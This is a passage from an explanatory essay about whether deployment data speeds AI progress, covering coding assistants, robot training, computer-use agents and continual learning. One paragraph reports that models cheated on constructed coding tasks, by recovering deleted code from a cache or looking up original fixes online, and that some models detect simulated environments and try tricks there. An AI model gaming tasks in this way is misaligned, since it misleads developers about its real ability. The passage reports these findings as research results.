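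Programmers may not need the best model for much of their work. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 people each replayed one of their own sessions with three unnamed agents, with a simulated version of themselves giving the instructions. Twelve learned that a smaller, cheaper model would have been enough. Cursor reports that its models' workload has grown 10- to 100-fold, but an agent uses far more tokens than a line of autocomplete. We also can't tell from this growth how many users came because of training on usage data, and without that figure we can't soundly estimate the loop gain for coding.

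### Style, success and new abilities

A coding assistant can learn from use to fit its users' style, succeed more often at tasks it sometimes completes, or do things it could not do before. The last of these matters most for forecasts of general AI.

There is good evidence that coding assistants learn to fit their users through use. Tab learned to predict when programmers want a suggestion, and GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft's employees raised acceptance in several programming languages, though it gives no figures. Some of this benefit doesn't require training. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's correction into a lasting rule and, where possible, an automatic check on the agent's later actions. The underlying model doesn't change, so the learning is within-user.

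Alibaba's experiment is the best evidence for higher success rates. The Qwen team trained one version of a model to imitate the engineers' sessions, regardless of how the engineers had reacted. It trained another on the same sessions, making replies more likely if the engineers had approved of them and less likely if they had objected. The second version solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from open-source projects, compared with 54.2% for the first. On an internal benchmark, the second version scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for the first.

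Tests grade the SWE-bench solutions, so this gain doesn't depend on anyone's taste. It compares the best version each method produced, and it measures only what the reactions added, not the full value of the sessions. Replies that engineers disliked were also useful for training. When a simpler method that adjusted how much the model learned from each reply left out the disliked ones, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%.

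Researchers can check whether training has given a model new abilities by letting it attempt each problem several times. If its average score rises but the share of problems it solves at least once stays flat, it has only become more reliable. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found that both rose during training, and concluded that the model was reaching correct solutions it had not found before. This evidence is not conclusive, because the original model might have found some of those solutions with more attempts. The training also took place in simulated coding environments, and the published results from training on live use include no such test.

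Outside rankings don't show how much Cursor learned from its users either. Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But it started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. Both contributed to the result, along with anything Cursor learned from its users.

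### Why pay for tasks when users bring their own?

A constructed task comes with a way to grade the answer. Alibaba's system, for example, takes a bug fix from a public project, separates the repair from its tests, and restores the broken code. It keeps the task only if the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. Cursor also removes a feature from a working program, asks the model to rebuild it, and grades the result with the program's existing tests.

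The model can also attempt a constructed task many times; Microsoft uses eight attempts. If each attempt independently has a 25% chance of success, at least one of the eight will succeed in 90% of cases, and training can compare it with the failures on the same problem. A user normally sees one attempt, so the developer has to compare results across different people and projects, which is one reason live feedback is noisy. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer needs large batches of live feedback to make progress.

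The difficulty of training problems also matters. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model began to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones as training went on. Users can't be relied on to supply harder problems, because they have little reason to keep giving an agent work it fails at. Failures in a simulation also don't waste anyone's working time.

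As with chatbots, some of the most useful sessions are unavailable for training. GitHub began training on individual customers' Copilot data in April 2026 unless they opted out, but it excludes business accounts, as The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports.

These are also good reasons for laboratories to buy tasks from outside suppliers. The laboratories are paying for hard problems with dependable graders, which logs of everyday work rarely contain.

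Constructed tasks have their own faults. The Qwen team found instructions that referred to private discussions and tests that required code to reproduce the original programmer's typos. Models also cheat on these tasks. Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and some of Alibaba's agents looked up the original fix online. On three versions of SWE-bench, the Qwen team's model solved 28.57% of problems by cheating and 40.22% without cheating. After the team added better quality checks and monitoring, those figures were 0.56% and 60.53%.

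Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes detect that a simulated environment is fake and try tricks there. Running the actual product during training removes some of the differences between simulation and real work. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) does this with a finished coding agent, but the tasks still come from a constructed collection. The person giving the instructions is the hardest part to simulate.

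Usage can show developers which tasks to build. Cursor drew its main benchmark from its own engineers' sessions. The median task required 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks. Its description was 390 characters long, compared with at least 1,185 in the public benchmarks used for that comparison. Real requests were larger and vaguer than the usual tests. A few hundred staff could probably reveal this as well as a million customers could, though customers would bring more unusual projects.

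### From one line to a whole task

Coding assistants passed the usefulness threshold several times, once for each kind of work, and each kind left different records.

| Work the assistant does | How the programmer responds | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Completes a line | Accepts it or keeps typing, within seconds | Whether the programmer wanted that code |
| Suggests the next edit | Accepts, dismisses or ignores a change nearby or in another file | Which edits belong together |
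| Carries out a request in conversation | Corrects the agent and keeps or deletes its code, often within an hour | Where it misunderstood or made a mistake |
| Completes a whole task in the background | Judges the result, perhaps hours later | Whether the job as a whole succeeded |

The threshold for completing a line is low, because programmers can ignore a bad suggestion after a glance. Tencent's assistant had many regular users even when they were rejecting about three in four suggestions. Suggesting changes to existing code is more intrusive. In Copilot's previous system, programmers dismissed 6.9% of these suggestions, compared with 2.4% of those that appeared as grey text.

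Records from one stage can help a developer reach the next. Microsoft had many examples of single edits but few of several connected edits. It made more connected examples partly by taking programmers' editing histories and joining consecutive changes that served the same purpose. Conversations with a chatbot would not have supplied these examples.

Making Composer a useful agent seems to have depended less on customers. An early prototype was fast, but users did not find it capable enough for everyday work, according to AI Engineer, a conference for software developers. Cursor decided the model would be ready when its own programmers chose to use it every day. It reached that point because the agent learned to call several tools at once and to search code by meaning, neither of which obviously required customers' data.

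Longer tasks also give users fewer results to judge. An agent that takes two hours per task produces at most four results in an eight-hour day, compared with hundreds of suggestions from autocomplete. Jackson and colleagues expect each judgement to be clearer, because the user assesses a complete outcome. People can run several agents in parallel to get more results, but Smith reports that checking the work is becoming the main bottleneck. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over half within eight months. If users approve that code without reading it, the logs will record a success even when the code is bad.

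## Can developers cross the threshold without users?

Developers can often cross the usefulness threshold without users. They can pay people to produce data, let a model practise by itself, or keep staff ready to take over when the product fails. Robots are a hard test because developers began with almost no data on how a robot should move. Even so, robots now fold laundry and pack orders for paying customers. But each substitute for usage data lacks something that real work provides, so a deployment data loop could still help later.

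### Is there a 100,000-year data gap?

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, and notes that no similar supply of data exists for robots. A robot model needs recordings that pair camera images with arm movements. Training adjusts the model until the movements it predicts match the recorded ones.

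Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of data, collected in under a year. At that rate, Goldberg calculated, collecting as much data for a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years.

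The estimate of 100,000 years of reading is about right for the largest models. At 240 words a minute without a break, a person would read roughly 17 trillion tokens in that time, and Potter says that developers train the biggest models on tens of trillions. But GPT-3 learned from only about 300 billion tokens, which would take about 1,800 years to read. Nobody knows how many hours of towel-folding are equivalent to an hour of reading, so the amount of data a robot needs could be far from both figures.

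The assumption of a constant collection rate was out of date within months. The start-up Generalist had about 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025 and more than 500,000 by April 2026, according to Trendflows' *The 99% Line*. Half a million hours is 57 years of continuous recording. Collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,600 years at the average rate over those five months, or about five years if the collection kept growing by the same percentage. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer. Generalist's recordings are also a different kind of data, because the company records people's hands instead of robots.

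### Paying people to demonstrate

The traditional way to make robot recordings is teleoperation, in which a person moves a robot through a task by remote control. The recordings match what that robot's body can do, but every hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the operator's time. A start-up selling an alternative says on its Y Combinator page that the robot often costs $40,000 or more. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate. Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

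Investors can pay for a lot of this. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose models for robots, had no revenue but was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). If an operator and a robot together cost $50 an hour, $1 billion would buy about 2,300 years of demonstrations. That is more than GPT-3's 1,800 years of reading, but only about 2% of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

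Generalist avoids the cost of the robot by having people wear pincers on their hands that record their movements and surroundings while they do ordinary tasks. The company trained its GEN-1 model on these recordings and then gave it about an hour of robot data for each new task. Generalist's *GEN-1* compares the model's success rates with those of its predecessor, GEN-0, and of a version that learned each task from scratch.

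| Task | From scratch | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These results are strong evidence that a robot can become reliable at a simple job without customers, or even a large store of robot data. They don't show how much of the gain from GEN-0 to GEN-1 came from data, because Generalist also changed its algorithms and used more computing power. The company's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* provides better evidence on the effect of data. In blind comparisons on real robots, models that had learned from more recordings succeeded more often after the same 5.6 hours of training on a task.

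The 99% figures also cover tasks that suited the model, and Generalist acknowledges that it did not reach that level on other tasks it tried. Some of its demonstrations are also short. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help, but a robot that fails on 3.4% of shirts would complete such a run about one time in 20.

### Can collected data make robots general?

Many technology leaders expect large datasets to do for robots what they did for chatbots. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, are among those who think humanoid robots will perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years. Results from 2026 give this view more support than it had when Goldberg wrote.

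In April, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded T-shirts with a type of robot for which it had no folding data, according to ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills*. In August, Generalist released GEN-1.5, which can attempt a new task without retraining after a person demonstrates it once for 3 to 12 seconds. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li Yuan, 2026) describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan and tipped them into the bowl.

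The robotics company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to it. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if they finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Training on the recordings evidently helped the robots work in unfamiliar homes, but presumably few households would keep a robot that leaves almost half its jobs unfinished.

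Data collected without users has therefore taken robots further on repeated tasks at a fixed workstation than on varied work in strangers' homes. Companies run these tests themselves and choose the tasks, so the results are better evidence of progress than of how the robots would perform for a customer.

### Simulation and video

Simulation replaces the robot, the operator and the workplace with computing power. In 2025, Figure had a virtual copy of its robot try to walk millions of times and rewarded it for doing well. The resulting model also worked in the physical robot, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*.

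Simulation is much less reliable for handling objects. Whether a gripper holds a glass or drops it can depend on a difference of less than a millimetre, on how the material deforms and on friction from tiny surface irregularities. Goldberg explains that developers can't measure these details well enough to reproduce them, so a simulated grasp can look right and still fail in reality.

Online video has the opposite problem, since it shows real physics but lacks measurements of people's movements. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, some of it showing people cooking or folding clothes. Software can track their hands approximately, but Goldberg does not expect it to recover precise three-dimensional movements in the foreseeable future. Generalist's pincers avoid both problems by measuring real movements as people make them.

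### Letting the robot practise

A robot that only copies people doesn't learn to correct its own mistakes. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduces Recap, a method that lets a robot learn from its own attempts. The robot tries a task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator also takes over to correct a mistake.

A second model then learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish. It uses these predictions to score each stretch of movement by its advantage:

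advantage = steps the robot was expected to need before − steps it is expected to need after − steps taken

If the robot takes 50 steps and the expected number of steps remaining falls from 400 to 320, the advantage is 30, meaning it has progressed 30 steps more than expected. Training labels movements as good or bad according to this score and keeps both kinds. During deployment, the software instructs the robot to produce good movements.

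On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, Recap more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains took surprisingly few attempts. For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers ran two rounds of 300 attempts, and successes per hour rose by 50%. The first round had already raised the success rate above 90%, so the second mainly made the robot faster. Assembling boxes took two rounds of 960 attempts. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

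If every attempt had used its full time limit, each laundry round would have taken 17 hours of robot time and each box round 160. A developer can supply that much practice in its own building, so a robot can learn from experience before it has customers. But people still had to judge the attempts, correct some of them and put everything back after each one. The robot also practised on clothes and boxes that the researchers had chosen, so it would not have met the unusual cases that customers bring.

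### Keeping people in reserve

A developer can also release a product that still fails often, if people are ready to step in. This lowers the quality that the product needs on the first day. Suppose a robot costs r dollars an hour to run, a worker costs w, and the robot with its human help gets s times as much done per hour as a worker. If a person has to control the robot for a share h of the time, using it is cheaper than employing a worker when

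r + h·w < s·w, or h < s − r/w

For example, a robot that costs $5 an hour and works at half the speed of a $20-an-hour worker saves money if it needs help less than 25% of the time. The formula assumes that helpers notice every failure and can fix it, which is reasonable for a badly folded shirt but not for surgery. Supervised driving works the same way, with the car's owner as the helper.

Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that two companies were using its models this way by February 2026. Weave's robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses. At both companies, remote staff take over when a robot gets stuck. One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, a person would be in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

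Data from this paid work also improved the robots. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the model's general training, missed grasps per load of laundry fell by 42% and interventions by 50%. Adding Ultra's data raised the number of items Ultra's robots packed per hour. These results measure fairly directly what deployment data add, because each compares versions of the same model with and without the customer's data.

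But the tests show only that each company's data improved that company's own robots. They don't show whether Weave's laundry data would help a robot pack boxes, or whether another laundromat would see the same gain. The report also doesn't give the number of loads in the comparison.

Human corrections teach a robot only part of what it needs to learn. Amin and colleagues found them useful for large mistakes but not for subtler qualities such as speed, because taking over interrupts the robot and even experts do it inconsistently. A company that relies on corrections must also pay staff for every shift, so it can't expand cheaply until the robot needs less help.

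### Starting with an easier job

Goldberg wants developers to begin with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings mostly don't, such as sorting packages, and to combine AI with conventional engineering. Separate modules use geometry and physics to plan each movement. Engineers can test and repair each module by itself, so the robot becomes reliable enough to sell before anyone has a huge dataset. The robot's work then supplies data for learning related skills. Goldberg accepts that AI trained on enough data will eventually do better without this engineering, and mainly disputes how soon that will happen.

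The main example is Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded. In four years its machines sorted over 100 million packages and recorded 22 machine-years of data, which works out to about 520 packages per machine-hour. The machines drop a package and need human help a few times an hour, so they fail on less than 1% of packages. They were reliable enough to be useful at one job years before Generalist reported 99% reliability on several, which supports Goldberg's claim that engineering gets a narrow product to market sooner.

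The evidence that such products will close the data gap is much weaker. Ambi collected an average of 5.5 years of data per year, and at that rate 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years to collect. Waymo, Goldberg's other example, has driven 270 million driverless miles, or about 1,500 years of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour, but driving data is of little use for teaching a robot to pick things up. Most factory robots already work around the clock, but Goldberg notes that companies save little of their data, partly because the robots repeat the same few movements.

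Goldberg reports that data from sorting helped Ambi develop a package-stacking machine, but gives no figure for how much it helped. If skills carry over only to similar tasks, a developer will need many narrow products to build a general one.

Physical Intelligence is trying to get that variety from other companies. In October 2026 it began letting them train its models on their own data and run the results on their own robots. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the routine as collecting demonstrations, training, testing, and using the failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, took four days to get a robot smoothing parts for its own assembly. This could become an across-user loop, since the company expects to learn more as people use its models more, but it hasn't yet published a measurement of that effect.

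### Loops without customers

Software agents can practise far more cheaply than robots because a developer can run thousands of virtual computers at once, reset them instantly and often check results with a program. Two projects train agents this way to operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Both call their method a flywheel, although no customers take part.

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that repeatedly trains on its own attempts at tasks. After a checking step sorts the attempts, the next version learns to imitate the good ones, while the poor ones go into an earlier, broader stage of training. The new version then produces a larger share of good attempts, which supply more examples to imitate. UI-TARS-2 completed 47.5% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, and improved clearly on its predecessor. The report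 attributes the improvement to several changes made together, so the loop's own contribution is unknown.

People still supplied much of the data the loop started with. ByteDance collected tutorials and demonstrations from the internet, but these ran out quickly and rarely explained why someone took a step. So it installed recording software on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some were experts, and others were novices figuring out an unfamiliar program. These recordings resemble usage data but also include the annotators' reasoning, which customers seldom explain. A company can evidently buy some of the data that deployment would provide.

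Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Master*, went further in using outside material. Their system finds instructional videos for more than 650 applications and identifies the clicks and keystrokes they show. It breaks these into small reusable operations, combines them into new tasks, and has an agent attempt the tasks on virtual computers. After each round of training, the researchers collect more material in the areas where the model still fails. The three main rounds added 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks. A final stage trained the model by trial and error on about 12,000 more.

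| Benchmark | Starting model | CUA-Master |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld Verified | 54.6 | 80.2 |
| WeaveBench | 13.5 | 43.9 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 0.8 | 36.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1.3 | 25.0 |

These are large gains for a system with no users, but general progress could have produced some of them anyway. Qwen-3.8-27B, a newer general model of the same size, does about as well on both versions of OSWorld, though it scores only 14.1 on WeaveBench.

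This kind of loop also has a threshold, because the agent must succeed at some tasks before it has successes to learn from. Of the longest tasks, which involved 50 operations across eight applications, the agent completed none when it had to start again after each mistake. It completed 18.7% when the system instead returned it to the last point before the mistake and gave it a hint about what had gone wrong. Developers can therefore start such a loop without customers by making the practice easier.

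The quality of the labels also mattered. Another AI model does the labelling, which involves interpreting the videos, writing the tasks and diagnosing the failures. Yu and colleagues found that the agent improved more in every round when this model was stronger. The agent still improved when each version did the labelling for its successor, but much less.

This matters for forecasts of the best AI systems. A small model can catch up quickly by learning from a stronger one, but the developer of the strongest model has to rely on that model's own labels, human experts or automatic checks. A leading model might label its own work much better than the 27-billion-parameter model used in the experiment. Automatic checks also add information that the model lacks, and the final stage, which relied on them, raised scores on the two hardest benchmarks by about 15 points each.

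### What is left for users to add

Substitutes let a product cross the threshold sooner, but the product then improves less from use. In the small model of the loop, a tenfold increase in seed data adds 4 points of quality before launch. Because research adds 10 points a year, the product crosses the threshold almost five months sooner. With seed data equal to one month of usage data, the first year of use adds 4.5 points. With ten times as much seed data, it adds only 1.4 points (1.74 × ln(22/10)).

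A forecaster who expects good seed data to produce an early launch should therefore expect a smaller burst of improvement afterwards, because predicting a full-sized burst as well would count the same improvement twice.

The calculation treats an hour of seed data as equal to an hour of use, but this assumption fails for robots. Physical Intelligence had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and Weave's records still halved the interventions because customers' laundry contained something the demonstrations had missed. The burst should therefore be larger for robots in strangers' homes than for many computer tasks, where a developer can reproduce the work and check the results automatically. The developer can also keep generating data for those tasks after launch. That progress belongs in g, the rate of improvement from everything except use, because it would continue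 even if nobody used the product.

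## Would AI that learns on the job make deployment the main source of progress?

An AI system that learned from its work as people do, and shared the lessons among all its copies, could make deployment a much larger source of progress than it is now. Deployment would become the main source only if extra experience kept producing large improvements and customers let developers use that experience. No leading model is known to learn this way yet. As of late 2026, agents improve at work mainly by keeping notes, which help with later similar tasks but leave the underlying model unchanged.

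### One learner with millions of copies

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models make poor employees because they don't get better with practice. His video editors improved over many months by noticing small things. A model writing an essay with him can pick up his style after four paragraphs, but it loses that understanding by the next session. Models lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a separate training run.

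Copies of an AI could pool what they learn on the job, whereas each person has to learn separately. If one copy learned to prepare tax returns and another to edit films, a merged version could do both. Patel concluded that such a system might soon become superintelligent, or far more capable than people, even if researchers found no better algorithms. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that even odds by the end of 2028 were about right, because automated research would speed up the search for better learning methods.

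Patel doubts that notes can do the same job. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by letting each beginner try once and then write instructions for the next one. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that an AI can read hundreds of thousands of words of instructions at once, write its own tools and retry from the same starting point any number of times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that AI falls short of people only in degree, in that it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each attempt.

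Better learning would not necessarily make deployment the main source of progress. In the small model of the loop, the share of long-run progress that comes from usage data equals the loop gain, G, so deployment is the main source only if G exceeds one half. If continual learning made every hour of work ten times as informative, the stock of useful data would be ten times as large. The example product would get a one-time gain of 4 points, but its loop gain would remain 0.087.

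Pooling the experience of a thousand copies also brings a one-time gain of 12 points if all of that experience is relevant. A one-time gain could still be very large if the experience covered jobs the model had never practised. But for deployment to keep producing most of the progress, either each tenfold increase in experience would have to add far more than it does in the example, or people would have to respond to better AI by using much more of it.

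### What agents can learn at work in late 2026

An agent can carry experience to its next task in two ways. It can save text, such as notes or records of earlier attempts, and read it before starting. Its developer can also use that experience to change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning from records of earlier attempts with learning through weight updates, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The agent attempted 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library or repairing queries to one database. Each task was scored before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time without memory, 49.4% when it could read records of earlier attempts, and 51.6% when it had both the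 records and weight updates.

Saved text therefore produced most of the improvement, which is evidence against the saxophone comparison, at least for tasks on a computer. But each setting had only 21 to 44 tasks. An agent that worked for years would have far more experience than it could reread, and weight updates might then matter more. Agents with records also looked up less information, but they often skipped checks that the new task required. Weight updates restored some of those checks.

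The experiment was also easier to learn in than most workplaces. The agent made 16 attempts at a time, and an automatic grader scored each one. This was within-user learning, where what the agent learns stays in its own setting, so it doesn't show that experience from many customers can improve one general model.

Larger models have learned less than one might expect. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran agents with and without memory on the same sequences of tasks and calculated

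gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it edited itself. In one task, agents answered 40 questions about a database with confusing names, and the researchers renamed the tables halfway through. Agents often stuck to early beliefs even after feedback showed those beliefs were wrong. Results varied a lot. One agent captured 65% of the possible gain in sales forecasting, while the best agent overall gained almost nothing on three of the six tasks. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers did not test weight updates.

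*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests newer models on 120 professional projects, each with five assignments that build on one another. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise failed work once after feedback, and finishing 28 projects. These figures measure how well agents do connected work, but not how much they learned from it, because the researchers did not repeat the test with the agents' memories erased. The software around the model clearly affects the results. With the same six models and one revision allowed, the average pass rate was 28.2% with one agent program and 16.8% with another.

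ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five models through 12 hours of work on each of 134 tasks. Their average scores fitted the curve

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

where t is hours of work, Smax is the score the model would eventually approach, tmid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how sharply the curve bends. For Claude Opus 4.8, Smax was 55, tmid was 0.8 hours and β was 0.93. These values give a score of about 30 after one hour, 51 after 12 and 53 after 24. One agent's practice at one task therefore levels off within a day. The curve doesn't tell us whether experience from a hundred tasks would help with the next one.

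Lasting changes to leading models still come from their developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how companies usually freeze a model's weights before release, collect feedback, then train and test a new version. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no frontier model could learn through its weights while in use. Cursor comes closest, with a five-hour cycle for updating its coding agent. Each round is still a separate training run with its own tests, but if rounds became short and cheap enough, the difference from learning during use would hardly matter to a forecaster.

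Companies have good reasons to be careful about updating a model's weights after deployment. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists several, including privacy, the loss of old skills, and poisoning, in which someone deliberately feeds the model harmful examples. It predicts that weight updates will begin with valuable, high-volume work that produces clear feedback, a description that fits coding. Developers can also train a small add-on for one customer and leave the main model unchanged. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way, but that the method suits only small updates.

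Notes may be enough for many purposes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better note-taking and longer memory will make notes quite useful over 2026 and 2027. But notes are harder to pool. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a finding that giving one model another's notes can make it perform worse than having no notes, because they also contain the first model's habits. Sharing notes only among copies of the same model would avoid that problem, but no model can read the notes of a million copies before each task.

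Patel's proposed solution, which he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge, is for agents to bring their experience back to a "hive mind" model that learns from all of it in batches. Cursor already does something similar with programmers' sessions. Patel's June argument depends on experience in one occupation helping copies that work in another, which none of the benchmarks above measured.

### Would the leading company pull away?

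In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wrote that he did not expect the first company with continual learning to leave its rivals behind. He thought the first version would be partial, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Rivals would work out how the early product functioned and copy it. The model would also learn less from each additional copy of it put to work. The first thousand AI consultants might learn a great deal, but Patel doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He added that earlier data loops, such as engagement with chatbots, had done little to reduce competition.

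In the long-tail model, suppose each copy handles 1,000 cases and α is 2. A thousand copies together leave about 0.07% of cases unlearned, and a million leave about 0.002%, so the extra copies prevent only about seven failures in every 10,000 cases. That difference would hardly matter in most consulting, but it could decide whether people let the AI work unsupervised where a single failure would be a disaster.

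Imitation may protect competition less than Patel suggested, because a rival that copies the leader's learning method doesn't get the experience the leader has collected with it. The rival could recover some of that experience by training on the leader's answers, as researchers have done with ChatGPT's. Earlier data loops were weak, but they are limited evidence about AI that learns on the job, because chatbots with frozen weights learned little from each conversation.

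Patel returned to the subject in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, predicting that having the best model would become a bigger advantage once deployment became part of training. That model would attract the most complicated work and the most feedback, which would improve it further. Companies would also feel pressure to release their best models sooner. His example of a delayed release is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company used internally from February 2026 but did not release to the public until June.

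These two positions are consistent if Patel means only that a lead will be worth more than it is today. With a loop gain of 0.3, a one-point lead from research grows to about 1.4 points and then stops growing. The positions conflict if he means that the leader's advantage will keep accelerating, which requires a loop gain of at least 1. Diminishing returns per copy make a gain that high harder to reach, and Patel didn't explain in August why they would no longer limit the leader.

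The disadvantage of releasing a product four months late also mostly fades within a year. If two copies of the example product each start with seed data equal to one month of use, and one is released four months after the other, the early product is 1.9 points ahead a month after the second release because of its extra data. A year after the second release, the lead is down to half a point, which is less than three weeks of progress from research. The early company would benefit for longer only if it used its brief lead to win customers who stayed.

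Patel expects customers to stay with their AI provider. A programmer can now start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's, but replacing an AI that has spent months learning a firm's habits would be more like dismissing an experienced employee. This lock-in comes from within-user learning, so it could make a company very profitable without speeding up AI progress. Profits can pay for research, and *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that, in the long run, income from deployment has to justify the cost of training. But that money adds to g rather than to the data feedback loop.

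### Does practice have to come from customers?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, makes a stronger claim than Patel. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), he argues that an AI confined to a data centre could not become good at most work, however clever it became at AI research, because models get good at what they practise. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing a game. Code is an exception because the text of the code is itself the work. Reed adds that more efficient learning can't help if the relevant data don't exist.

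Reed also rejects simulation, for two reasons. First, a laboratory can't tell whether its AI has improved at a job without seeing real results. Reed cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows whether customers will buy a new product until it is on sale. An isolated AI would therefore get better at its tests without getting better at the work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

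The weakest step in Reed's argument is the one from needing real data to needing deployment. Reed concedes in a footnote that an AI company could build factories, hire workers and record them with cameras and motion sensors. Developers already pay for similar recordings to train robots and computer-using agents. Reed answers that this would still be slow and expensive, and would tie progress to the physical economy. That may well be true, but then the company's budget would limit progress, not its number of users.

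Reed also assumes too readily that where records are missing, knowledge is missing too. A manager who changes industries has no experience of the new one, yet may do well within months because older skills carry over. Even when a company can learn the answer only from the market, it can learn some of it from a few trial customers. How many trials an AI needs depends on how much it learns from each one, so efficient learning does matter once there are any data.

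### Can a learning method leave the laboratory?

The research organisation Forethought's reply, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), predicts that AI will first take over AI research and then design a method that learns from as little data as a person does. Forethought's site names no author for the article, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* attributes the argument to Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought.

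According to Forethought, critics confuse trained models with the methods that train them. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the method behind AlphaZero produced networks that mastered both games. Engineers designed the transformer, the architecture of most language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Human brains evolved among hunters but can learn string theory. AI researchers could develop a training method on mathematics and coding, then check whether it also works for a computer game, accounting software and an awkward government IT system. If it did, it would probably work for other jobs too.

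Each job would then need only a modest amount of real data. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems doing research inside a data centre rapidly improve their successors.

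Three hundred working years is about 700,000 hours. Generalist trained its robot models on a similar amount of data, spread over many tasks, and they were still unreliable at some of them. The planned recordings would therefore be plenty only for a model that learns much more efficiently than today's.

They would also cover many people, but each for only a short time. A thousand people recording for four months would produce no example of a two-year project, just as adding products did not lengthen Amazon's sales histories. Cost is a smaller problem. At $50 an hour, the recordings would cost about $35 million per job, or about $35 billion for a thousand jobs. Transformer estimates that AI companies currently spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. The recordings would cost less if people made them while doing work their employers already paid for.

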